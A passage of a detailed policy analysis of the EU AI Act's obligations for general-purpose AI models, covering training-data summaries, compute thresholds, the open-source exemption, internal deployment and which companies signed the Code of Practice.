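|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, 40,000th by amount of text | Its domain, the crawler's name, the months of collection | Which articles the company used |
| Poet with a blog, 900,000th | That the company crawled personal blogs | Whether this blog was one of them |
| Magazine whose pages came through Common Crawl | The name of the archive, with a link | Any list of domains |
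| Novelist whose book was in the private collection | A general description of the collection | Its title, and probably the name of the collection |

The newspaper can check whether its robots.txt file excluded that crawler in those months, and complain if it did. The poet can only ask the company, which doesn't have to answer, though the Commission recommends that it does. The magazine could search Common Crawl's index for its pages, provided the company says which of the archive's many versions it used.

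### Too weak, or too intrusive?

Rightsholders say these rules leave them to prove infringement without the evidence they need. In March 2025 their organisations said the third draft gave authors and performers "no meaningful assistance" in enforcing their rights, as Fortune reported. The final text addressed part of this criticism, but it still gives a novelist no way to find out whether a company trained a model on a particular book.

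Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own blueprint for the template, found many of its ideas in the Commission's version but thought the Commission had watered down the detail. Its main example in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* is the use of broad ranges where the blueprint asked for precise figures. Kieran Maynard, who collects the summaries in a dataset, found that GPT-5.5 and an open model with three billion parameters both fall in the top range for text, so readers learn little about either model from the range.

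Developers, by contrast, object that the Code demands too much. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, it warned against departures from EU copyright law and requirements that expose trade secrets. xAI called the copyright part an overreach and did not sign it. The legal complaint has some basis, although signing the Code is voluntary. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law, while the Code adds a complaints procedure and promises about output that the EU's copyright directive does not contain.

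Trade secrets are a more serious concern. How a company selects and mixes its data affects the quality of its model, and developers have become more reluctant to disclose these choices as competition has grown, according to Slaughter and May.

In its notice, the Commission told rightsholders that the Act requires a "summary", which rules out a list of individual works, and pointed them to mediation and the courts. In response to developers' concerns, it did not require them to disclose the exact mix of sources, and it asked for little information about licensed data because the rightsholders concerned already know about their own contracts.

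The Act's wording favors the Commission's argument against a list of works. The Commission's position on trade secrets also seems reasonable, because a list of 200,000 domain names without quantities would hardly help a rival. Warso and Keller argued in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that the lists would be nearly identical anyway, since all the large developers train on more or less everything publicly available. If they are right, companies may have less to fear from competitors than from legal action by rightsholders.

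### A year with few summaries

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Google released Gemini 3 in November and Mistral released its 3-series in December. All three companies had signed the Code, but none published a summary using the template at release. Instead, their technical documents included a few lines on training data. OpenAI's document had a single sentence, which listed public internet data, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers.

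In January 2026, researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla searched for all published summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that they found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not presented as a summary.

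They scored these five documents on up to 242 points. Transparency covered whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covered whether people could find it, understand it and act on it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
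| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The results show that a developer with modest means can fill in the template well, but not that every developer would find it as easy. Bria trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. A company that has crawled the web for years has much more to describe.

Google and OpenAI said at the time that they were still working out what the rules required, according to press reports that Blankvoort and colleagues cite. The Commission had published the template six months earlier. In March, Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries.

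The prospect of fines seems to have changed this. By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, the Dublin group had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Later that month the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

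The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. The lab has graded 64 of them and lists 46 models whose summaries appear to be missing.

| Developer | Summaries found, for example | Transparency | Usefulness | Apparently missing, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | GPT-5.6 Sol, Sora 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 |
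| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | C+ | C | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Veo 3.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ | none listed |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C | Devstral 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C | none listed |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ | none listed |

Ten of the 64 graded summaries scored at least B+ on both measures, and none of the ten came from a company in this table.

The list of missing summaries is preliminary. Some of these models may not need their own summary, because the template lets one document cover several models with the same training data. The list also leaves out some developers, including the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

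The grades also need some caution. Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward companies that volunteered more information, so a C does not mean that a company broke the law. One person scored each of the first five documents and a second checked the result, which is less reliable than two independent scores. Nearly all the systematic evidence comes from this one group, but anyone can check its main criticisms against the summaries.

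### What the summaries leave blank

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is a good example of the large developers' approach. OpenAI follows the template's structure and answers many of the questions. It names its crawler, GPTBot, and says it collected data from roughly 2018 to December 2025. It confirms that it trained on conversations with ChatGPT users, where their settings allowed it, and on the output of its own earlier models.

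The template then requires a list of the most relevant domains. OpenAI gives categories, such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", and names no websites. The question about commercial licences from rightsholders has boxes for yes and no, but OpenAI adds a third box marked "Other" and ticks it. OpenAI names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and does not specify which versions.

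In the example above, neither the newspaper nor the magazine would learn anything useful from such a summary. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's section on crawled data 73% for transparency but only 24% for usefulness. The summary was also late. OpenAI released the model in the EU on 23 April 2026, and the version the lab assessed in July was dated 26 June.

As of August 2026, the lab had not found any provider that named the websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version, and some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not know which ones to block. Several summaries were hard to find. OpenAI, for example, linked to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act rather than from the models' documentation.

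The missing domain lists are the clearest failure, because the template explicitly requires them and the Commission had already limited them to protect trade secrets. Their absence weakens the complaint that the template is too lenient, since nobody has yet seen what a large developer would disclose by filling it in properly.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) found that data transparency policies often fall short of their aims. Bommasani, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to write the Code's Transparency chapter.

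### Did OpenAI owe a summary for GPT-5?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. Euractiv reported that month that the model appeared to lack both a training summary and a copyright policy, according to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026). The 2026 article argues that GPT-5 had to comply from its release, because only older models have until August 2027.

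The weak point in this argument is its assumption that GPT-5 was legally a new model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI built GPT-5 from the same run as a model it was already selling, it could argue that the later deadline applied. If GPT-5 came from a new run, the summary was due on release. The sentence on training data in GPT-5's system card, its technical description, does not establish which run OpenAI used.

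OpenAI accepts the duty for later models. It says on its help page that it publishes summaries in line with its obligations under Article 53. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), dated 30 July 2026, states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of a prior model. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker lists GPT-5 neither as having a summary nor as missing one.

OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-5, but the answer also matters for other models. If a company can rename a product and still count it as a model from before August 2025, it can delay its summary until August 2027, when few people may still be using the model.

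## Which models and companies the rules cover

Whether OpenAI had to publish a summary of the training content for GPT-5 depends on what counts as one model, which the Act does not define. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this and most other questions about who must comply. The Commission published them on 18 July, two weeks before the obligations began.

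The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V and bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that reads the Act differently may have to win in court. The Commission can also amend the guidelines without approval from Parliament or the Council, so amending them is the easiest way to widen or narrow the law's scope.

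### When a model is general-purpose

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no measurable criteria. The Commission thought it unfeasible to list the abilities that make a model general, so it chose a two-part indicator. A model is normally general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text.

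The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft had a lower figure of 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows by comparing the two texts. The Commission explained that some of its original reference models were research projects by academics and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The law firm Freshfields noted that fewer models would qualify under the higher final figure.

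The final guidelines use eight unnamed reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The largest model falls below the compute threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while the smallest is above it because its developer trained it on far more text. The recitals' rule of thumb of a billion parameters would have included the largest model and excluded the smallest.

The Commission allows exceptions to the indicator in both directions. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and neither is one that only plays chess or forecasts the weather. By the same logic, a model that designs proteins but cannot produce language would normally fall outside Chapter V, even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

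### What counts as training compute

For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, above which the Act presumes systemic risk, it must count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
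| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only taught the engineers something | No |
| Training a "parent" model from which this one learns | No |
| Training reward models, which grade the model's answers during training | No |

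The most important exclusion is the computation used to train parent models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model can acquire much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The developer must count the computation used to generate private training examples with the parent, but not the much larger amount used to train the parent itself. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent and sell a capable small model whose counted computation stays below 10^25 FLOP.

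Developers may estimate the total from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. They may also estimate it from the model's design. For a typical large language model, the Commission accepts the approximation

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are needed to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

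A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. Meta's Llama 3 family included models of both sizes, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, also puts the smaller one below the threshold and the larger one at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model would have crossed the threshold with about 24 trillion tokens, so a developer can cross it by adding training data alone.

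The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25. Providers should make their first estimate before the main training run begins and keep checking it afterwards.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

When a developer uploads its model to a hosting site, the developer is the provider, not the site. If a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

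Companies that retrain another company's model are harder to classify, because thousands of businesses fine-tune models and few could fully document one. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

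For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Hardly any company trains someone else's model that much, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

A company may be unable to find out or estimate how much computation the original took. It must then use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, and this fallback can be far stricter:

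| Original model | A third of its actual compute | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, no systemic risk | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 405 billion parameters, systemic risk | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the additional obligations for such models. A modification can also raise a model's total training computation above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a company used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the 70-billion-parameter model, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25, because the computation used to train the original model also counts.

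The one-third rule protects small businesses from duties they could not meet, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a modified model is. Someone can remove the safety training from an open model using a tiny fraction of the computation that went into training it. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, because the rule is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. However, it would have to justify departing from its own threshold.

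The rule applies only to anyone other than the model's original developer. The Commission still counts a model as the same model no matter how much computation its original developer later adds.

### The open-source exemption

The open-source exemption covers the two documentation duties and, for providers outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must meet three conditions:

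- The licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model.
- The provider does not charge for the model, directly or indirectly.
- The parameters are public, together with information on the model's architecture and use.

These conditions exclude many models that people loosely call open. A licence fails if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large companies to obtain a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A licence may still require users to credit the developer and may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

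The Commission also defines payment broadly. A provider loses the exemption if users can access the model only on a website that shows them paid advertising, or if they must provide personal data for purposes other than security. The provider may still sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free model.

Many models could benefit. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, almost half of the models above 10^23 FLOP had downloadable parameters, and most of those were below 10^24 FLOP. Not all of the downloadable models had licences that would qualify.

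Lawmakers exempted open-source developers from the documentation rules because they assumed that publishing a model's parameters and architecture already provides much of the same transparency. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because publishing a model neither tests it for dangerous abilities nor reduces them. Publication also makes some safeguards impossible, since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people run on their own computers. Every open-source provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because a model's parameters do not show which works its developer copied.

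### Contesting the upper tier

A provider's most promising argument against its model's place in the upper tier is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission accepts that the level of ability needed to count as most advanced rises over time. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2023 but far behind it in 2026.

The provider should support its arguments with benchmark results, or with forecasts if it has not finished training the model. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's size, data, training techniques and expected use of tools. The Commission will weigh how far the model exceeds the threshold, and the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

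A provider cannot leave the upper tier by citing safeguards, such as its model's refusal of dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, the risk is still there and the provider must keep managing it. Otherwise, citing safeguards would be the easiest way to leave the tier, because every large developer has some.

The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The guidelines set no deadline for a decision, so a provider that releases models every few months might get its answer after the model is obsolete.

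### Models kept in-house or out of Europe

According to OpenAI's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. This led Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, to ask whether the Act covers such models and to warn companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

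The Act's wording mostly favours companies that use their models only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. The definition of such a model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The same paper offers a counter-argument, that "placing on the market" could include a company making a model available within its own business.

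The Commission took a position between these two. Under its guidelines, a model counts as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The law firm Weil reads this as a general exemption for internal use with two exceptions.

A bank that trains its own model and uses it to decide on loans to Europeans would be a provider. A laboratory that is only testing a new model probably would not. It is harder to classify an AI company that keeps a model to itself but uses it to write the software behind a chatbot it sells in Europe. If the company's engineers could easily do without the model, it is hardly essential to the chatbot, but that becomes harder to argue as they hand more of their work over to the model.

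The Commission could also apply the rules to internal use because it takes a broad view of what counts as a model. In its view, a model's lifecycle starts with the main pre-training run, and providers in the upper tier must manage risks throughout that lifecycle. If a company releases a model from the same run as its internal one, the AI Office could argue that the risk assessment should have covered the internal use too. That argument would not apply to a model from a run that never leads to a release, which may be the company's most capable model and the one with the fewest safeguards.

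A developer can also stay outside the Act by explicitly excluding its model from use in the EU. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The Commission treats the model as being on the EU market and the developer as its provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use in the EU. In that case, the software company becomes the provider. Weil advises American developers who want to avoid the Act to put this exclusion in their contracts.

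The exclusion moves the duties to the product's maker, which may be unable to perform them because it rarely knows what data the developer used or how the developer tested the model. This will probably discourage software companies from bringing such models into Europe. It does not address harm from outside Europe, such as an attack on a European hospital by someone using a model sold only in the United States.

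### How many models each line covers

Most public counts come from Epoch AI. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI also lists 33 models in the upper tier, at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might belong there. The list's newest models date from about mid-2025, so the number must now be considerably higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 upper-tier models by the end of 2028.

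| Threshold | Models worldwide | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | at least 324 | May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and possibly 22 more | about mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 | end of 2028 (forecast) | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 30 | start of 2027 (forecast) | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 FLOP | more than 200 | start of 2030 (forecast) | Epoch AI |

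These counts include some models that were never on sale in Europe, which have no duties under the Act, and models released before August 2025, which have until August 2027 to comply. Many developers also keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could mean that Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is below the 10^25 threshold.

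### Pressure to move the threshold

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany wanted a threshold higher than 10^25 FLOP to spare their own companies. France had an interest in the change because Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used between 1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train each of Mistral Large and its successor. Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to write the Code, also supported a revision.

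The Commission planned to brief member states on the subject that September. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

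One alternative is a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, and forecasts that it would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI's list gives a training compute figure, the largest is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. The rule would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 and covered six of the 25.

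A threshold that rose as companies trained larger models would keep the AI Office's workload manageable, but companies would need to know how much computation their rivals had used. It would also treat a model's danger as relative to other models, even though a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen does not become safer when someone else trains a bigger one.

### Compute as a first filter

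Critics of the threshold have a strong case that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Better algorithms and distillation let developers keep capable models below the threshold. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 get part of their ability from extra computation while answering a question, which does not count as training. GPT-4 is well above the threshold, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, although newer models overtook it long ago.

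In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) makes a more fundamental criticism, arguing that systemic risk in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for what nobody knows about these models. If so, replacing compute with another number would not solve the problem.

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and is looking for other criteria. It defends the measure mainly on practical grounds, because compute combines a model's size and the amount of its data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily, even before training. Epoch AI considers compute a useful proxy because benchmark performance tends to rise with it. A benchmark threshold would also have a weakness, because developers could stay below it by trying less hard to bring out a model's abilities.

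The compute threshold is a first filter, so some mistakes are acceptable if they can be corrected. Providers can contest their classification, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission has stated that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation, which matters for AI agents.

Removing outdated models from the upper tier is more reliable than adding dangerous ones that fall below the threshold, because companies have an incentive to request removal and already hold the evidence. They have no incentive to draw attention to a dangerous model below the threshold, so the AI Office or the scientific panel would have to find it. A threshold that is too low therefore mostly creates paperwork, while one that is too high relies on a small office to notice what it has missed. Raising the threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025 would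 have removed 23 of the 25 models with figures on Epoch AI's list, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and left only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4.

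## Who signed the Code and who refused

A company whose model falls under Chapter V must comply with it, but can choose how to prove compliance. The Commission would like companies to use the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Google and most other large Western developers signed the full Code, and xAI signed one of its chapters. Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

### What a signature does

On 1 August 2025, the day before providers' duties began, the Commission published its opinion that the Code was adequate. It found that the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The opinion allowed for monitoring, evaluating and adapting the Code later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general purpose artificial intelligence code*. The AI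 Board, made up of member-state representatives, separately assessed the Code and also found it adequate.

The Code remained voluntary after these assessments, but signatories could now cite it when the AI Office asked how they met their duties. The European Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. This gives them a regular chance to discuss with their regulator what the Code's vaguer terms mean.

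A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under the Act as a signatory and faces the same maximum fine. It must also show that its own methods are adequate. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that non-signatories would face more inspections. The Commission also scrutinises signatories, and in November 2026 it sent further questions about safety incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole Code.

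Companies may have less freedom to use methods other than the Code's than the Act suggests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concluded from the AI Office's first requests for information that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with the Code's three chapters another way. The Act only requires them to comply with the Act's articles. If Mätzler is right, the AI Office measures all companies against the Code, whether they signed it or not. But this is one lawyer's reading of the requests, and the Office could still accept a method quite different from the Code's.

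### A list that grew and then shrank

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. The number of companies that signed the whole Code has since gone up and down:

| Date | Signed the whole Code | Signed one chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | about 26 | xAI |
| April 2026 | 28 | xAI |
| September 2026 | 21 | xAI |

The first figure comes from Euronews and the other two from copies of the European Commission's web page. Between April and September 2026, one company, AI Studio Delta, joined the list and eight names disappeared: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

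The removals shortened the list by a quarter, and the Commission's page gives no reason for them. None of the eight is a large or well-known model developer, so some may have realised that they only built products on other companies' models and had no duties under Chapter V.

Eight of the 21 remaining companies are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. Cohere is Canadian and Bria AI is Israeli. Most of the others are European, including Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA and Pleias. AI Studio Delta, Dweve and Open Hippo complete the list. Many of these companies make models far below the systemic-risk threshold, so signing mainly commits them to the two short chapters on transparency and copyright.

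### The companies that signed everything

By 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, OpenAI and Mistral had both said they would sign it, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). On 21 July, Anthropic said it would sign too, and argued that the Code would advance transparency, safety and accountability.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had written safety frameworks, so they had less to build than a company starting from nothing. They could also expect the Code to impose similar work on their competitors. Mistral had far less money than the American companies, and the French government had fought against binding rules partly on its behalf. A ready-made way to show compliance may be worth more to a smaller company, which cannot afford a large legal team to devise another.

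Google took until 30 July to announce that it would sign. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the company also warned of unintended consequences from parts of the AI Act. Its complaints about copyright and trade secrets were similar to those of companies that refused to sign. Google evidently thought it could keep objecting to the rules after signing. When it signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content on 24 July 2026, it again raised concerns, warning that more regulatory complexity could harm Europe's competitiveness.

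### xAI signs the longest chapter

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement carried by The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it said it supported AI safety but found other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an overreach.

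xAI accepted by far the most demanding chapter and rejected the two short ones. Its objection to the copyright chapter is easy to understand, since that chapter contains commitments about complaints and output that the Act does not spell out. Rejecting the transparency chapter gained it much less, because the main part of that chapter is a form for information that the Act already requires and that the AI Office can request anyway.

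In September 2026 xAI was still listed as a signatory to only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission says xAI must therefore show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. xAI has done at least part of this by publishing a training summary for Grok 4.5.

### Meta refuses

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said Meta shared the concerns of European companies that had asked for more time. By then the Commission had made clear that companies could leave out individual chapters, so Meta could have signed the Code without its copyright chapter, as xAI did two weeks later.

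Meta was still missing from the Commission's list in September 2026, although it had joined other voluntary schemes. On 28 July 2026 it said it was signing the code on labelling AI-generated content. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) points out that a company can reject one code and accept the other without contradiction, since one covers models and the other covers marking their output.

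Refusing the Code for general-purpose models is also less trouble than refusing the labelling code, because the company has to convince only the Commission. A company that refuses the labelling code must defend its own method before authorities in different member states.

In September 2026 Meta also signed an American safety pledge with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, after a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Meta therefore does not object to outside scrutiny as such. The American pledge is part of a self-regulatory approach, whereas the AI Office can use a company's promises under the Code when investigating a breach of the Act.

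Meta's safety policy overlaps with the Code but covers fewer risks. Under the policy, Meta tests its models for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity risks and loss of control, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*. The Code's four compulsory risks also include harmful manipulation and radiological and nuclear harm. Meta says in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) that it also did broader safety testing, so it may have looked at some of these risks outside the policy. Meta published the report, whereas the Code asks signatories to publish only summaries, and only when necessary.

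Meta's absence from the Code's signatories has become more important since 2025. On 12 October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's duties under the Act depended on whether it published the model's weights, the parameters that let others run it.

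That is true only if Muse Wonder does not carry systemic risk, which is unlikely for a model that Meta compares with the best in the world. Models with systemic risk lose the open-source exemption, as The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* points out, so publishing the weights would probably not exempt Meta from any of its documentation duties.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code has evidently not led it to keep its new AI products out of the EU. Κωστάκη (2026) reports in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* that on 30 November 2026 the Commission confirmed Meta had told it about the coming EU launch of its Muse agent, an assistant that acts on a user's behalf.

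### The Chinese developers

No Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories in April or September 2026. The missing companies included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the best downloadable models. Alibaba had, however, met Alexander Peukert, who wrote the copyright rules, to discuss the third draft.

Their reasons are harder to establish than Meta's. All three publish the weights of many of their models, which makes some of the Code's safeguards hard to apply. That cannot fully explain why they did not sign, because Mistral also publishes weights and did sign.

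The safety chapter may also have seemed irrelevant to some Chinese companies in 2025. DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters to process each token. The Commission's formula, applied to those active parameters, gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is a third of the systemic-risk threshold. This argument weakens as Chinese companies train larger models, and it never applied to the chapters on transparency and copyright.

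Staying out of the Code does not mean that a company ignores the Act. DeepSeek, for example, has published a training summary for DeepSeek-V4.

### How many of the riskiest models come from signatories

Few companies disclose how much computation they use, so any figure for the share of models with systemic risk that come from signatories is an estimate. One can be based on the 14 large language models named in the AI Accountability Lab's tracker for seven leading developers, excluding smaller models and video generators. This assumes that each model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and is on the EU market, which is least certain for Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V4.

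The tracker's examples leave out several models from companies that did not sign the Code, so a wider count adds Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, and one model each from Alibaba and Moonshot. xAI counts as a signatory here because it signed the Code's chapter on systemic risk.

| Developer | Signed the safety chapter | Models in the first count | Models in the wider count |
|---|---|---|---|
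| OpenAI | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Google | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | No | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | No | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba and Moonshot | No | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **14** | **18** |

Signatories made 12 of the 14 models in the first count (86%) and 12 of the 18 in the wider one (67%). The true share is probably between these two figures. It depends on how often companies release new versions, and OpenAI and Anthropic do so very often. Only five of the nine developers in the table (56%) signed the safety chapter.

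The Code therefore covers most of the riskiest models but does not cover almost half of the companies that make them. The AI Office has to assess the methods of each company outside the Code separately, which takes more staff time than checking a company against the Code, which the office already knows.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Meta's claim that the Code goes far beyond the Act can be tested by comparing some of its measures with the articles they implement.

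| Subject | The Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" (Article 55) | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Testing | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods (Article 55) | Use independent outside evaluators for most models |
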